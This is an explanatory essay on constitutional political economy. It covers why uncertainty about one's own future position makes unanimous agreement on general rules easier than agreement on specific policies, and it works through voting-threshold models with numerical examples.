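# Uncertainty about one's own future as a source of agreement on rules

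## Rules, policies and the difficulty of unanimous agreement

Constitutional political economy is the branch of economics that studies how people choose the rules they live under and how those rules then shape what people do. One of its founding arguments, which Buchanan and Tullock (1962) made in *The Calculus of Consent*, is that people agree more easily on a lasting, general rule when they cannot foresee how it will affect them than on a policy whose winners and losers they can already name. The argument is closely related to the veil of ignorance in philosophy, behind which people imagine that they do not know who they are. Buchanan and Tullock instead assume that people know who they are but not where they will stand later.

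A legislature might vote on whether to subsidise the country's steelmakers out of general taxation. Steelworkers know they will gain, and bakers know they will pay. The legislature might also vote on a standing rule that whenever a sudden shock cuts any industry's sales by a third, a common fund supports that industry's workers for a year. A baker can't tell whether he will draw on the fund over the next thirty years or only pay into it. A steelworker can't be sure either, though he may suspect that steel is a less stable trade than bread.

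The vote on the standing rule is a constitutional choice, one that sets the rules under which people will make later decisions. The vote on the steel subsidy is an in-period choice, a choice of policy under existing rules. A person's position is their place under a rule (income, office, majority or minority, winner or loser). People know their positions in the steel vote but mostly do not know them in the vote on the fund.

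Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes Buchanan's most frequent illustration, a poker game. The players first settle the rules, and then each chooses how to play a hand. "Constitutional" therefore covers far more than a nation's founding document. Hamlin (2021), in *The rule of rules*, describes rules as nested. A university's founding statutes, for example, are constitutional for the university, although they sit beneath national law. A legislature could pass the shock fund as an ordinary statute, and the fund would still be constitutional relative to the payments made under it. It would be a weak constitution, because the next legislature could repeal it. Hamlin, who says Buchanan never published a definition of a rule, defines it as an authoritative guide to individual behaviour that holds across people, circumstances and time.

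### Why everyone has to consent

A majority is quicker to reach than unanimous agreement, but Buchanan and Tullock want more than a majority because they recognise no scale of the public good apart from what individuals want. An economist therefore cannot declare a change beneficial by measuring it against such a scale. When two people swap apples for oranges, an observer infers that both gain because both agreed. Buchanan and Tullock apply the same inference to politics and call agreement among everyone in the group "the only real measure" of improvement. A majority vote does not support this inference, because in a group of 100 the 51 who win may gain far less than the 49 lose.

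There is also a logical reason to require unanimity when choosing rules. If a majority adopts majority rule, its right to do so must rest on a further rule, which somebody must also have chosen. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage. Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, concludes that majority rule does not justify itself and gets whatever legitimacy it has from the prior agreement of the people subject to it. People may still unanimously agree to let a majority decide ordinary business, if they expect the time they save to be worth more than what they lose when they are outvoted.

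The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already proposed this test for taxation in 1896. According to Thomas's *Knut Wicksell* (2023), he wanted parliaments to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it. If the spending is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost must leave every party better off, and all of them can approve it. Wicksell took failure to find such a division as the "sole possible" proof that the project is not worth the sacrifice.

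Suppose three farmers are considering a bridge that costs 90. It is worth 60 to the first, 30 to the second and 10 to the third, or 100 in all. With equal shares of 30, the third farmer loses 20 and votes no. With shares of 54, 27 and 9, all three come out ahead (by 6, 3 and 1) and can vote yes. If the bridge cost 110, any division that raised the full sum would charge at least one farmer more than the bridge is worth to him, so a unanimous vote would be impossible.

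Wicksell expected governments to take on more under this arrangement, not shrink, because opposition to useful public projects would fade once people were certain they would never pay more than they or their representatives had accepted.

### How one person can stop a deal

Unanimous agreement is difficult when some people know they will lose. The bakers, for example, have no reason to approve the steel subsidy. The steelmakers could compensate them, but if the subsidy merely moves 100 from taxpayers to the steelmakers, full compensation moves the 100 back and cancels the subsidy. Compensation works only where the change creates a surplus, as the cheaper bridge does.

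Even people who would gain from a project can refuse to agree to it in order to get more of the surplus. A bridge that costs 90 and is worth 100 to the three farmers creates a surplus of 10. Because the bridge needs her vote, the third farmer can claim that it is worth nothing to her and offer to pay nothing. The other two must then cover the whole 90, which is exactly what the bridge is worth to them, and she keeps the entire surplus. But the first farmer can likewise refuse to pay more than 50, and the second can refuse to pay more than 20. These threats cannot all succeed, and if nobody gives way, the bridge is not built even though it is worth more than it costs.

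Strategic bargaining weakens Wicksell's test more than its admirers tend to admit. Failure to agree shows that a project is worthless only if bargaining takes no time or effort and people report honestly what they want. Buchanan and Tullock accept the point about bargaining and devote a chapter to it. Each party conceals his real preferences to get a larger share, the effort produces nothing for the group, and afterwards everyone can see that they would have done better to agree without haggling. The incentive to bargain this way grows as the required majority approaches the whole group, because each remaining vote becomes harder to replace. Buyers in a competitive market can go to another seller if they dislike the terms, but citizens who dislike their neighbours' terms can rarely find another state.

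Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice that worried Wicksell, who was willing to accept approximate unanimity. The reference entry *Wicksell, Knut* puts the relaxed threshold at three quarters or seven eighths of the votes. This stops a lone holdout from blocking a proposal, but it also lets the other voters impose a loss on someone whom the proposal really does harm.

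### What Buchanan and Tullock actually claim

Buchanan and Tullock address the problem of people who know they will lose by having the group decide before anyone knows who the losers will be. A person who cannot predict whether he will win or lose has no separate interest to defend, so he has less reason to refuse. This real but partial ignorance of how a rule will affect one's own future position is called the veil of uncertainty.

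They claim only that agreement "seems more likely" on general rules than on the later choices that people make within those rules. The claim compares the same people making two kinds of decision, so the outcome of a constitutional convention cannot test it alone. Delegates who fail to agree on a constitution might have done even worse on a list of subsidies, and their success would confirm the claim only if there were some reason to think that they would have failed on the subsidies.

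Agreement may still be slow or fail. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to disagree at first about how various rules would work, and they hope that discussion will narrow the gap, as it might among players settling the rules of a card game before the deal. Their most important qualification, as they call it, is that the participants must be equals in the sense that no differences among them offer a predictable basis for permanent coalitions. A dominant group that knows it is already in power would never, on economic grounds, grant the others an equal part in government. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society split along class, racial or religious lines if one bloc is clearly dominant when the rules are chosen. They add that this should not be overemphasised, since even very mixed societies qualify as long as people can move between groups.

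That is a large concession, because many of the societies most in need of new rules are divided in just this way. King raises a related doubt in *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan. When a real proposal to change the rules arrives, people can often work out how it would affect them, and those who foresee a loss will not consent. King leaves open whether uncertainty is enough to make the demand for unanimity workable.

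Finally, the claim is silent on whether the rule that people agree on is just. It predicts where agreement will be easier to find.

### Gambles, and odds that nobody knows

People who choose a rule without knowing their own future position are choosing among gambles. Suppose a worker has an even chance of earning 100 or 36 (in thousands a year). The average is 68, but the step from 36 to 68 probably matters more to her than the step from 68 to 100, so average income does not accurately measure how good the gamble is for her. Economists therefore have a standard method of assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and averaging the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the gamble's expected utility.

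Let her utility be the square root of her income, a common textbook choice. Then 100 has a utility of 10 and 36 has a utility of 6, so the expected utility of the gamble is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. A sure income of 64 also has a utility of 8, so 64 is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. It is below the gamble's average of 68, so she is risk averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A person with no aversion to risk would have a certainty equivalent of 68.

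Now suppose that half the population will end up at each income, and that a fund could pool the money and pay everyone 66 after running costs. A person will vote against the fund if she already knows that she will earn 100. With the same tastes, she will vote for the same fund if she faces an even chance of either income, because that gamble is worth only 64 to her.

The calculation needed a probability of one half. Economists speak of risk when people know the odds, as with dice or a large pool of insured houses, and of uncertainty when they don't. The distinction is usually credited to Frank Knight, who taught Buchanan at Chicago. Nobody knows the odds that some invention will ruin the baking trade within thirty years. The baker can still estimate them and compute an expected utility, but the steelworker may make a different estimate. The two can then want different rules even if neither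 has any idea who will need the fund.

Buchanan and Tullock use the word "uncertain" throughout, but the situation they describe is much closer to risk. The person in it assumes that he will sometimes be in the winning group and sometimes in the losing one, with his preferences scattered "more or less randomly" across the issues. This assumption in effect gives everyone similar odds, and a good part of the expected agreement comes from it rather than from ignorance itself.

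### Do people agree, is the agreement good, does it bind?

These questions are separate, and evidence on one does little to settle the others. The claim about rules and policies concerns whether people agree.

Buchanan would have resisted asking separately whether the agreement is good because, if individuals are the only source of value, their voluntary consent alone makes an arrangement legitimate. But what people will consent to depends on what they already hold. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. Everyone can accept a scheme that taxes the householders to pay the factory's owners for cleaner equipment. By the unanimity test that is an improvement, although the victims are paying the polluter. King raises a harder case, a land reform in which the present owners or their forebears took the land by force. Under the unanimity test,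 the reformers would have to buy them out. King defends the standard by arguing that anyone who drops it must put another in its place, and that people sure of their own standard are tempted to force it on everybody else. That is a good reason to value agreement, but it does not show that whatever people agree on is good.

Unanimous agreement on a rule does not ensure that people will keep to it. Hamlin defines a rule as guiding action without guaranteeing compliance, and something can be a rule even if nobody enforces it. This matters because, as Knight argues in a passage Vanberg quotes, all the players of a game share an interest in people obeying the rules, but each also has a private interest in winning, and hence in cheating. The shock fund would face this problem acutely. If it passed unanimously and the steel industry collapsed twenty years later, the bakers would know that they were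 the ones paying, and a motion to abolish the fund would be an in-period choice like any other.

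## How uncertainty about one's own position could produce agreement

Buchanan and Tullock made the argument in 1962, in only a few pages of *The Calculus of Consent* that list qualifications to a theory of voting rules. They start from the fact that a rule governs a long series of later decisions. A baker who votes on the shock fund is deciding about thirty years of claims, some of them from industries that do not exist yet. Buchanan and Tullock then assume that he is "uncertain as to what his own precise role will be" in any of those decisions.

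They infer that the baker has no interest separate from anyone else's when he chooses the rule. He is still self-interested, and a bakers-only fund would suit him if he knew that he would stay a baker and that baking would be the trade to collapse. Since he knows neither, it is in his interest to choose the fund that would be best for someone who might end up on any side of any claim. The steelworker, if equally uncertain, reasons the same way and chooses the same fund.

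People who are uncertain about their own future positions have much less to bargain over. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players settling the rules of a game, an analogy they credit to the economist Rutledge Vining. Each player does best to seek the rules that make the game most interesting for the average player, so the discussion avoids the "intense conflicts of interest" that arise once play begins. The analogy makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because shuffling randomizes the cards but not the players' talents. A player with an excellent memory knows before the first deal that he should press for games that reward memory.

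Buchanan and his readers called this idea a "veil" only later, when they compared it with the veil of ignorance in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) use the term "veil of uncertainty" and trace the idea to the 1962 book.

### What it would take to back a biased rule

To show that there is usually enough uncertainty, Buchanan and Tullock ask what would have to be true before a self-interested person backed a rule that favours his own group. Take a steelworker who wants the fund to cover only metal industries. On their account, all of the following must hold:

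1. He can predict what kinds of claims will come up.
2. He can predict how a general fund would settle some of them.
3. Some of those settlements would be worse for him than what a different rule would give.
4. There is such a rule (here, the metals-only fund) that would serve him better on those claims.
5. His gain there outweighs whatever he loses on all the other claims, including those he cannot foresee.
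6. Everyone else will agree to it.

They grant that the first four may often hold. But the steelworker would have to be "almost omniscient" to know that he would gain on balance. They argue that without that knowledge, even a person who could dictate the constitution alone might choose a general rule. The steelworker has no such power, because the bakers can refuse the metals-only fund.

Both replies are weaker than they look. The bakers can block the metals-only fund, but that does not make the steelworker accept the general one, and under unanimity he can block that too. He does not have to be omniscient to have a good reason to hold out. He only has to think it likely enough that he will gain, for example because he puts the odds at three to one that steel will be the industry in trouble. Whether people agree therefore depends on how uncertain they are, and Buchanan and Tullock do not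 quantify that.

### What makes the veil thicker

A veil is thicker the less people know about themselves or their future positions. According to Brennan and Buchanan, it thickens when a rule covers more cases and when people expect the rule to last longer.

They illustrate coverage with a dairy farmer, who will oppose a cut in the support price of milk because it will almost surely make him poorer. He might still support a rule that ended political interference in all prices. He would lose on milk but might gain on feed, fuel and machinery, so the net effect is harder to work out. They illustrate duration with a balanced-budget rule, which would be meaningless if it applied to only one year's budget. Over several decades, today's taxpayer may become a pensioner, a public employee or the owner of a failing business. They add that both effects hold whether the person wants money or something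 else from the rule.

The dairy farmer example also shows the limits of making a rule cover more cases. If price support provides half his income and the general rule would make his purchases 5% cheaper, he can easily work out that the rule would leave him worse off. Adding cases makes him unsure whether he would gain only if they matter enough to him to offset the one he already knows about.

The three farmers could haggle over the bridge because each was going to pay a separate share. Brennan and Buchanan observe that a person also has much less to gain by holding out when the same terms must apply to everyone, because he cannot win special terms for himself. They concede that this requirement can also make agreement harder. People who trade apples for oranges can go home with different baskets, but citizens who want different things must accept the same rule.

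A rule can become so general that it is too vague to be useful. Suppose the drafters of the shock fund replace its test, a fall of a third in sales, with "any industry in serious difficulty". The new wording covers more cases, and nobody can tell in advance which industries will benefit. But somebody will later have to decide what counts as serious difficulty, and by then everyone will know that the steelworkers are out of work. The vague wording only postpones the dispute to the in-period stage, when people know their positions.

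Buchanan and Tullock describe the same problem with redistribution. If a constitution allows a majority to transfer income, the winning coalition can tax everyone else and pay itself, and nothing ensures that the money goes from rich to poor. A person who wants protection against poverty may therefore refuse to grant this open power and try to write a definite plan into the constitution instead. A general rule is useful when it covers many cases in exact terms, as does the test of a fall of one third, which any industry can meet.

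Duration has a different limit, because the longer a rule lasts, the more likely it is to stop fitting the circumstances it was written for. A test based on sales makes sense for steel and bread, but it would work badly for an industry that gives its product away and earns its money from advertising. People who foresee this will want a way to amend the rule. But easy amendment shortens the period for which anyone can count on the rule, and people can predict their own positions better over a short period. Brennan and Buchanan call rules "quasi-permanent", which allows for some amendment. The right amount depends on how fast circumstances change compared with how fast people's positions change.

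A long-lasting rule also raises the stakes for anyone who knows his position. A known loss of 10 a year adds up to 10 under a one-year rule and 300 under a thirty-year rule. Duration helps agreement only if people move between positions while the rule is in force.

### Two groups and one pool

The argument is easiest to test on a rule for sharing income. In one example from Buchanan and Tullock, two hunters agree before a hunt on how to divide the day's catch. Without such a rule, the hunter who brought home more would probably credit his own skill, and he would be very reluctant to give up as much as he might have agreed to that morning.

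The other version is what they call income insurance. Extra income matters more to a person in a bad year than in a good one, so he would like to pay in during good years and draw out during bad ones. He will struggle to buy this from a private insurer. He cannot assume that his good and bad years will balance over a lifetime, and he rarely starts with enough wealth to pay for the cover. The insurer may be unable to enforce the contract, and has to worry that a customer with a guaranteed income will make less effort to earn. The person may therefore look to the whole community to provide the insurance by rule.

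Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, one on the coast and one inland. One group will have an income of 100 per person and the other 36. A proposed rule would pool the money and pay everyone the average, 68. As with the worker in the earlier example, each person's utility is the square root of income.

If everyone knows that the coast will be rich, an inland voter votes yes because the pool raises her utility from 6 to √68, or about 8.25. A coastal voter votes no because it lowers hers from 10 to 8.25, so the rule fails.

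If each group instead has an even chance of being the rich one, everyone faces the worker's gamble, which has an expected utility of 8. The pool gives 8.25, so everyone votes yes.

To find where agreement breaks down, let *p* be the probability that the coast will be rich. Without the pool, a coastal voter's expected utility is

10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*.

She accepts the pool if 6 + 4*p* is less than 8.246, which means *p* must be below about 56%. The inland group's chance of being rich is 1 − *p*, and its members also accept only if that chance is below about 56%, so *p* must be above about 44%. Both groups accept only when *p* is between about 44% and 56%.

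| Chance that the coast is rich | Coast's expected utility without the pool | Inland's expected utility without the pool | Votes on the pool (worth 8.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.00 | 8.00 | Both accept |
| 55% | 8.20 | 7.80 | Both accept |
| 60% | 8.40 | 7.60 | Coast refuses |
| 75% | 9.00 | 7.00 | Coast refuses |
| 100% | 10.00 | 6.00 | Coast refuses |

This range is narrow. At 60% the coastal group refuses, even though it is still very unsure of its future and ends up poor in two cases out of five. Running costs narrow the range further. If they take 2 per person, so that the pool pays 66, both groups accept only between about 47% and 53%. If they take more than 4, nobody accepts even at equal odds.

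Higher stakes widen the range of odds at which people accept the pool. If one group will have 132 and the other only 4, the average is still 68, but a person will now accept the pool until her chance of being rich reaches about 66%. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's point that uncertainty leads people to concentrate on avoiding disastrous results. They imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random and lets that person decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but almost everyone would reject the rule, because the harm they could suffer under someone else's power far outweighs what they could expect to gain from holding it.

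When the coast refuses at 60%, it is refusing equal shares rather than insurance as such. Its certainty equivalent is 8.4² = 70.6, and the inland group's is 7.6² = 57.8. These add up to about 128, while the two incomes add up to 136, so a rule that paid 74 on the coast and 62 inland would leave both groups better off than the gamble. But this rule names the groups and gives them different terms. Once rules can do that, each side can haggle over the surplus of nearly 8, just as the farmers could over the bridge. Insisting on equal terms avoids the haggling but gives up some deals that both groups would have accepted.

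The same arithmetic shows how a pool's duration and starting date affect votes when people change places. Suppose half the population earns 100 and half earns 36, and from each decade to the next three in ten people in each half swap positions. Someone who is rich today has a 70% chance of being rich in the next decade, 58% in the one after and 53% in the one after that. Over a pool that starts now and lasts fifty years, his chance of being rich averages about 66%, so he votes no. If he gives every decade equal weight, the pool would have to last about 140 years before his average fell below 56% and he voted yes. But if the pool started twenty years from now and ran for only twenty years, his average would be 55.6%, and he would vote yes. Delaying the start has far more effect than extending the life of the rule, because it leaves out the years in which he already knows his position.

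### What the agreement depends on

The pool wins unanimous support at even odds because people are risk averse. A person who cared only about average income would be indifferent at even odds, and would refuse as soon as his chance of being rich rose above one half. Buchanan and Tullock state this condition when they discuss redistribution, by assuming that each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. Without that assumption, they explain, an uncertain person would expect his gains and losses to cancel out over a long series of transfers, and would choose to have none because arranging them takes time and effort. Support for rules that increase the total does not depend on this assumption. A person with no aversion to risk can still support a rule for building worthwhile bridges if he expects to gain from it on average.

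Tastes must also be fairly similar, because under unanimity the person who minds risk least can veto an agreement. One person on the coast who likes risk can block the pool at even odds. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a footnote that sharp differences in people's utility functions could prevent unanimity on the constitution.

They express the need for nearly equal odds only in words, by requiring that people can move between groups and have no basis for permanent coalitions. This doesn't tell a drafter how uneven the odds can be before agreement fails. In the pooling example, the limit is about six percentage points either side of even, and a society can fall outside that range without having anything like a permanent ruling class.

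The calculation also uses a single value of *p* for both groups. If each group believes it has a 60% chance of being the rich one, both will refuse, even if the true chance is 50%. Buchanan and Tullock discuss disagreement about how a rule would work, but they leave it implicit that people must also hold compatible views about who is likely to end up in which position.

The example holds total income fixed, but a full pool removes any financial reason to earn 100 instead of 36. If people respond by working less and average income falls by more than about 6%, from 68 to below 64, the pool is the worse choice even at equal odds. Buchanan and Tullock raise this difficulty and say that moving the insurance from private companies to the community does not remove it, though people may be more willing to bear the cost if everyone is in the scheme.

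Finally, people must expect the rule to hold once they know their positions. If the group that ends up with 100 can leave the pool, everyone is left with the original gamble and its expected utility of 8. Buchanan and Tullock understood this temptation, since the lucky hunter in their story doesn't want to share when there is no prior rule. They implicitly assume that a rule made in the morning would be enough to make him share in the evening.

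## Which voting rule uncertain people would choose

Buchanan and Tullock set out to explain the voting threshold, the number of people who must agree before a group can act. As with the shock fund and the income pool, which are rules about who pays, the person choosing does not know how the rule will affect him, because he cannot tell which future votes he will win.

Suppose five households own a road together and split its costs equally. Over the years they will vote on many proposals for repairs, lamps and speed bumps, so they first have to decide how many yes votes a proposal needs to pass.

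### The two cost curves

Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* sets out a model with two costs. The external cost is the loss a person expects from collective decisions that go against his interest. It is highest if any one household can order work at everyone's expense. Each household will then have the stretch of road outside its own gate repaired whenever the work is worth more to it than a fifth of the bill, and the five households will spend far too much on the road. The external cost falls as more households must agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because nobody consents to a decision that harms him.

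The decision cost is the time and effort needed to reach the agreement a rule requires. It rises with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity, where a holdout is as hard to replace as any of the three farmers in the bridge example. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of a zoning rule that lets a fifth of the nearby owners block a change in how a plot may be used. Persuading 80% of the owners is much easier than persuading all of them.

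The chooser adds the two costs at each threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Buchanan and Tullock draw the curves without numbers, but the example of the five households can be used to add some. Suppose that each household is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think. With two possible votes each, the five households can vote in 32 equally likely ways. Under a three-vote rule, a proposal passes against a given household's wishes in 5 of those 32 cases, when that household votes no and at least three of the other four vote yes. The decision costs in the table are invented, and all costs are in days of one household's time over 32 proposals.

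| Votes needed | Unwanted decisions in 32 proposals | Decision cost | Total if an unwanted decision costs 1 day | Total if it costs 3 days | Total if it costs 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 46 | 451 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 36 | 333 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | **11** | 21 | 156 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 13 | **15** | 42 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

The best threshold rises from three votes to four and then to five as unwanted decisions become more harmful. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that a sensible constitution contains several thresholds. They expect people to insist on near-unanimity where collective action could confiscate property or redefine rights, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary services such as policing.

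The totals also show whether the households should act together at all. Suppose a household loses 3 days from an unwanted decision, and would lose 25 days if everyone looked after their own stretch of road. It would then join only under a three-vote or four-vote rule.

People can, without contradiction, adopt such a rule unanimously and then make everyday decisions without unanimity. When a household loses 3 days to an unwanted decision, the four-vote rule saves each household 25 days per 32 proposals compared with unanimity. Unanimous agreement is hard to reach, but the households need it only once, for the rule, instead of for every lamp and pothole.

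Nothing in this model favours simple majority. The halfway mark would stand out only if one of the two curves bent sharply there, and Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect that. They remark that 51 per cent of the voters "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent".

### The rule that most often gives a person his way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, gives a reason to single out majority rule. A person loses when the group does something they oppose, and also when it fails to do something they want. Buchanan and Tullock count the second kind of loss only within decision costs, as the value of bargains that people fail to make. Rae weighs both kinds equally and leaves out the time it takes to reach agreement. He asks which voting threshold makes the outcome match a person's own vote most often, if that person is equally likely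 to be on either side of each issue and everyone votes independently.

The answer is simple majority. Rae argued for it from examples, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, then supplied a mathematical proof that no other threshold does as well. (If the group has an even number of members, a threshold of exactly half ties with it.)

If a proposal needs three votes from the five households, a household that favours it needs at least two of the other four to join it, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. A household that opposes it gets its way if at most two of the other four vote yes, which also happens in 11 cases out of 16. Either way, the household has an 11/16 chance, or 0.69, of getting the outcome it voted for.

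With four votes needed, an opponent gets their way in 15 cases out of 16, but a supporter needs three of the other four votes and gets their way in only 5 of 16. The average chance of getting one's way is 10/16, or about 0.63. Under unanimity, an opponent always gets their way and a supporter does in 1 case out of 16, so the average is about 0.53, barely above the 0.5 chance from a coin toss.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000) shows that simple majority remains everyone's favourite even without even odds, as long as all members have the same chance of favouring change. That chance could be as low as 1%. Suppose that exactly three of the five households favour a proposal. Since nothing distinguishes one household from another, each has a three in five chance of being among the supporters, so each would want the proposal to pass. If only two households favour it, each is more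 likely to be among the opponents and would want it to fail. Majority rule produces both outcomes, since it adopts proposals with three supporters and rejects those with two. Even five very cautious households would not want a higher threshold, because each already has four cautious neighbours to help it vote proposals down.

### When an unwanted decision hurts more than a missed one

Rae's result also assumes that an unwanted decision and a missed one are equally bad. Rae notes that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. Let *w* be the number of missed decisions that a household finds as bad as one unwanted decision. With *w* = 2, getting a lamp it didn't want is twice as bad as going without one it did. The next table adds up the two kinds of loss and leaves out decision costs.

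| Votes needed | Missed decisions in 32 proposals | Unwanted decisions in 32 proposals | Loss if *w* = 1 | Loss if *w* = 2 | Loss if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 56 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | **10** | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 | **13** | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | **15** |

A household prefers three votes to four if 5 + 5*w* is less than 11 + *w*, which is true when *w* is below 1.5. It prefers four votes to five if 11 + *w* is less than 15, which is true when *w* is below 4. So the best rule for a household is three votes if its *w* is between 1 and 1.5, four if *w* is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity if *w* is above 4.

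The same reasoning covers a group of any size. If a share *x* of the members favours a proposal, and everyone has the same chance of favouring change, each member has probability *x* of being a supporter and 1 − *x* of being an opponent. He wants the proposal to pass if *x* is greater than *w*(1 − *x*), so his ideal threshold is *w*/(1 + *w*). A two-thirds rule suits people with *w* = 2, and the 80% rule for zoning suits people with *w* = 4. This assumes that everyone votes. If voting is voluntary and takes effort, the side with more at stake turns out in greater numbers, and a high threshold protects opponents more than it would if everyone voted. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, a two-thirds rule in a large election of that kind works as if opponents' preferences counted four times as much as supporters'.

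People with different values of *w* therefore disagree about the rule even though none of them knows which side he will be on. Discussion, which Buchanan and Tullock hoped would narrow early differences, will not settle this disagreement, because a household on a tight budget may simply fear an unexpected bill more than its neighbours do.

Uncertainty still narrows the dispute to whether to require three, four or five votes, because every household with *w* of at least 1 rejects the one-vote and two-vote rules. A four-vote rule is a tolerable compromise. It leaves the household with *w* = 1 only 2 worse off than under its favourite rule, and the household with *w* = 5 only 1 worse off. The households might settle on it, although under unanimity any of them could hold out for its favourite.

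### Lasting minorities

All of this assumes that different people lose from one vote to the next, but some members can gain by preventing this. Rae points out that three members of a committee of five could agree to decide each issue among themselves by majority and then vote as a bloc. Each of them would then get his way in 12 cases out of 16 instead of 11. The other two would have no influence and would get their way in only 8 cases out of 16, also down from 11.

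People may disagree about the voting rule when they already know how their interests divide them. Suppose that three of the households live near the entrance to the road and two live at the far end, and that the two ends want opposite things on every proposal. Under a three-vote rule, the near end always wins. If the threshold is four or five, no proposal passes, so each end gets its way whenever it opposes the proposal. If each end is opposed half the time, moving to a higher threshold would raise the far end's success rate from zero to 50% and lower the near end's from 100% to 50%. The far end would therefore prefer the higher threshold, while the near end would prefer the three-vote rule.

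The disagreement is smaller if the two ends are opposed on only one proposal in ten and everybody agrees on the rest. A higher threshold then raises the far end's success rate from 90% to 95% and lowers the near end's from 100% to 95%. If finding a fourth vote takes enough time to cancel a gain of five percentage points, even the far end will accept majority rule. A minority can therefore accept majority rule if conflicts are rare enough and unanimity is slow enough. Buchanan and Tullock's warning about permanent coalitions applies fully only where the same groups oppose each other on most of the important issues.

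A high threshold also protects a minority only from the majority's actions. If the far end is unpaved and the two households there usually want something built, they lose as often under unanimity as under a three-vote rule. Only a two-vote rule would let them build what they want, and it would also let the near-end households build whatever they liked. Rae concludes that factional exploitation is not unique to majority rule. He also considers separation, with French-speaking Quebec as one example, and observes that a minority that leaves may be unable to afford policies it would have had in the larger community.

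The minority could accept majority rule but limit what the majority may decide. If the road's constitution requires repair money to be spread evenly along its length, people at the near end cannot vote themselves a new surface at the expense of people at the far end. Buchanan and Tullock make this point about "general" legislation. When a collective decision can discriminate less between people, the external cost is lower at every voting threshold, and people will accept a lower threshold.

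A household that did not yet know which end it would live at would have a three in five chance of belonging to the majority, so it would win 60% of votes on average under majority rule, against 50% under a higher threshold. But with lasting blocs, majority rule would be a single large gamble between winning every vote and losing every vote. If the household values the share of votes it wins by its square root, as the voters in the pooling example valued income, its expected utility is 0.60 under majority rule and 0.71 under the higher threshold, so this risk-averse household would choose the higher threshold. When sides change from vote to vote, wins and losses roughly even out over the years, and risk aversion matters much less.

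### Voters who lean towards change or against it

People usually know something about their own leanings even when they do not know which issues will come up. In the model of Barbera and Jackson, each voter has his own probability of favouring change over the status quo, and everyone knows these probabilities when choosing the threshold. Voters who lean more towards change want a lower threshold than those who lean against it. At least one voter's favourite threshold is always simple majority or higher, and at least one voter's is always simple majority or lower.

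In one of their examples, six of ten voters favour change 99% of the time and four favour it 1% of the time. The six want a threshold of four votes. If exactly four people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all from the six, so each of the six has about a two in three chance of being a supporter. If only three people support it, that chance is just under one half. The other group wants a threshold of eight. Everyone prefers four to anything lower and eight to anything higher, so uncertainty rules out five of the ten possible thresholds but doesn't settle the choice among the other five.

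Barbera and Jackson then consider votes on changing the rule itself. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under it to replace it. Among these ten voters, only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable. With a threshold of eight, the six voters who want a lower one are two votes short. With a threshold of six, they have exactly enough votes to lower it to four. Because a high threshold is hard to replace, the cautious minority can keep one that most voters dislike.

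Sometimes no rule is self-stable. Barbera and Jackson's example has five voters, three of whom favour change half the time, a fourth 3/8 of the time and a fifth 3/16 of the time. The first three would use a three-vote rule to lower the threshold to two, and the other two would then use the two-vote rule to raise it again. This cycle looks easy to avoid. Lowering the threshold raises each of the first three voters' chances of getting their way only from 67.8% to 68.0%, while the other two voters' chances fall by about 11 and 25 percentage points. Even a small fixed loss from changing the rules would outweigh the first three voters' gain. The problem also disappears if the group bans thresholds below a simple majority.

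Another remedy is to set one threshold for ordinary decisions and a separate one for changing that threshold. In the model, simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change the rule, is stable for every mix of voters. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's two-stage picture but is weaker support than it seems, because when change requires unanimity, a rule survives as long as at least one person would object to each alternative, even if not everyone would have chosen it.

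California had the opposite arrangement. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 a ballot measure to cut it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

Leanings can also change in ways that people foresee. In *Voting on Majority Rules*, Messner and Polborn (2004) study reforms that cost money first and bring benefits later. Older people are more reluctant to reform than the young because they have less time to enjoy the benefits, or because they are wealthier and pay more of the tax. When people in the model vote on the threshold for future elections, the winning proposal requires more than a simple majority, because today's voters know they will all be older when the rule applies, and those who will then be young have no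 vote yet.

### Choosing before or after people know their leanings

Voters in Barbera and Jackson's model disagree because they already know how often they will favour change. If they choose earlier, when each expects to have much the same leanings as anyone else, simple majority is best for all of them. It sides with the larger group on every issue, so it satisfies the most voters in total, whatever the mix of leanings. A person who is equally likely to end up as any of those voters can therefore expect to be satisfied most often under simple majority. Harsanyi applied this kind of reasoning to whole societies.

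So people who are uncertain about their future positions would agree on a single threshold if their uncertainty leaves them all with the same chance of favouring change, the same relative dislike of unwanted and missed decisions, and no reason to expect a lasting bloc. They would choose simple majority only if they considered the two kinds of loss equally bad. If they all had *w* = 2, they would agree just as readily on two thirds.

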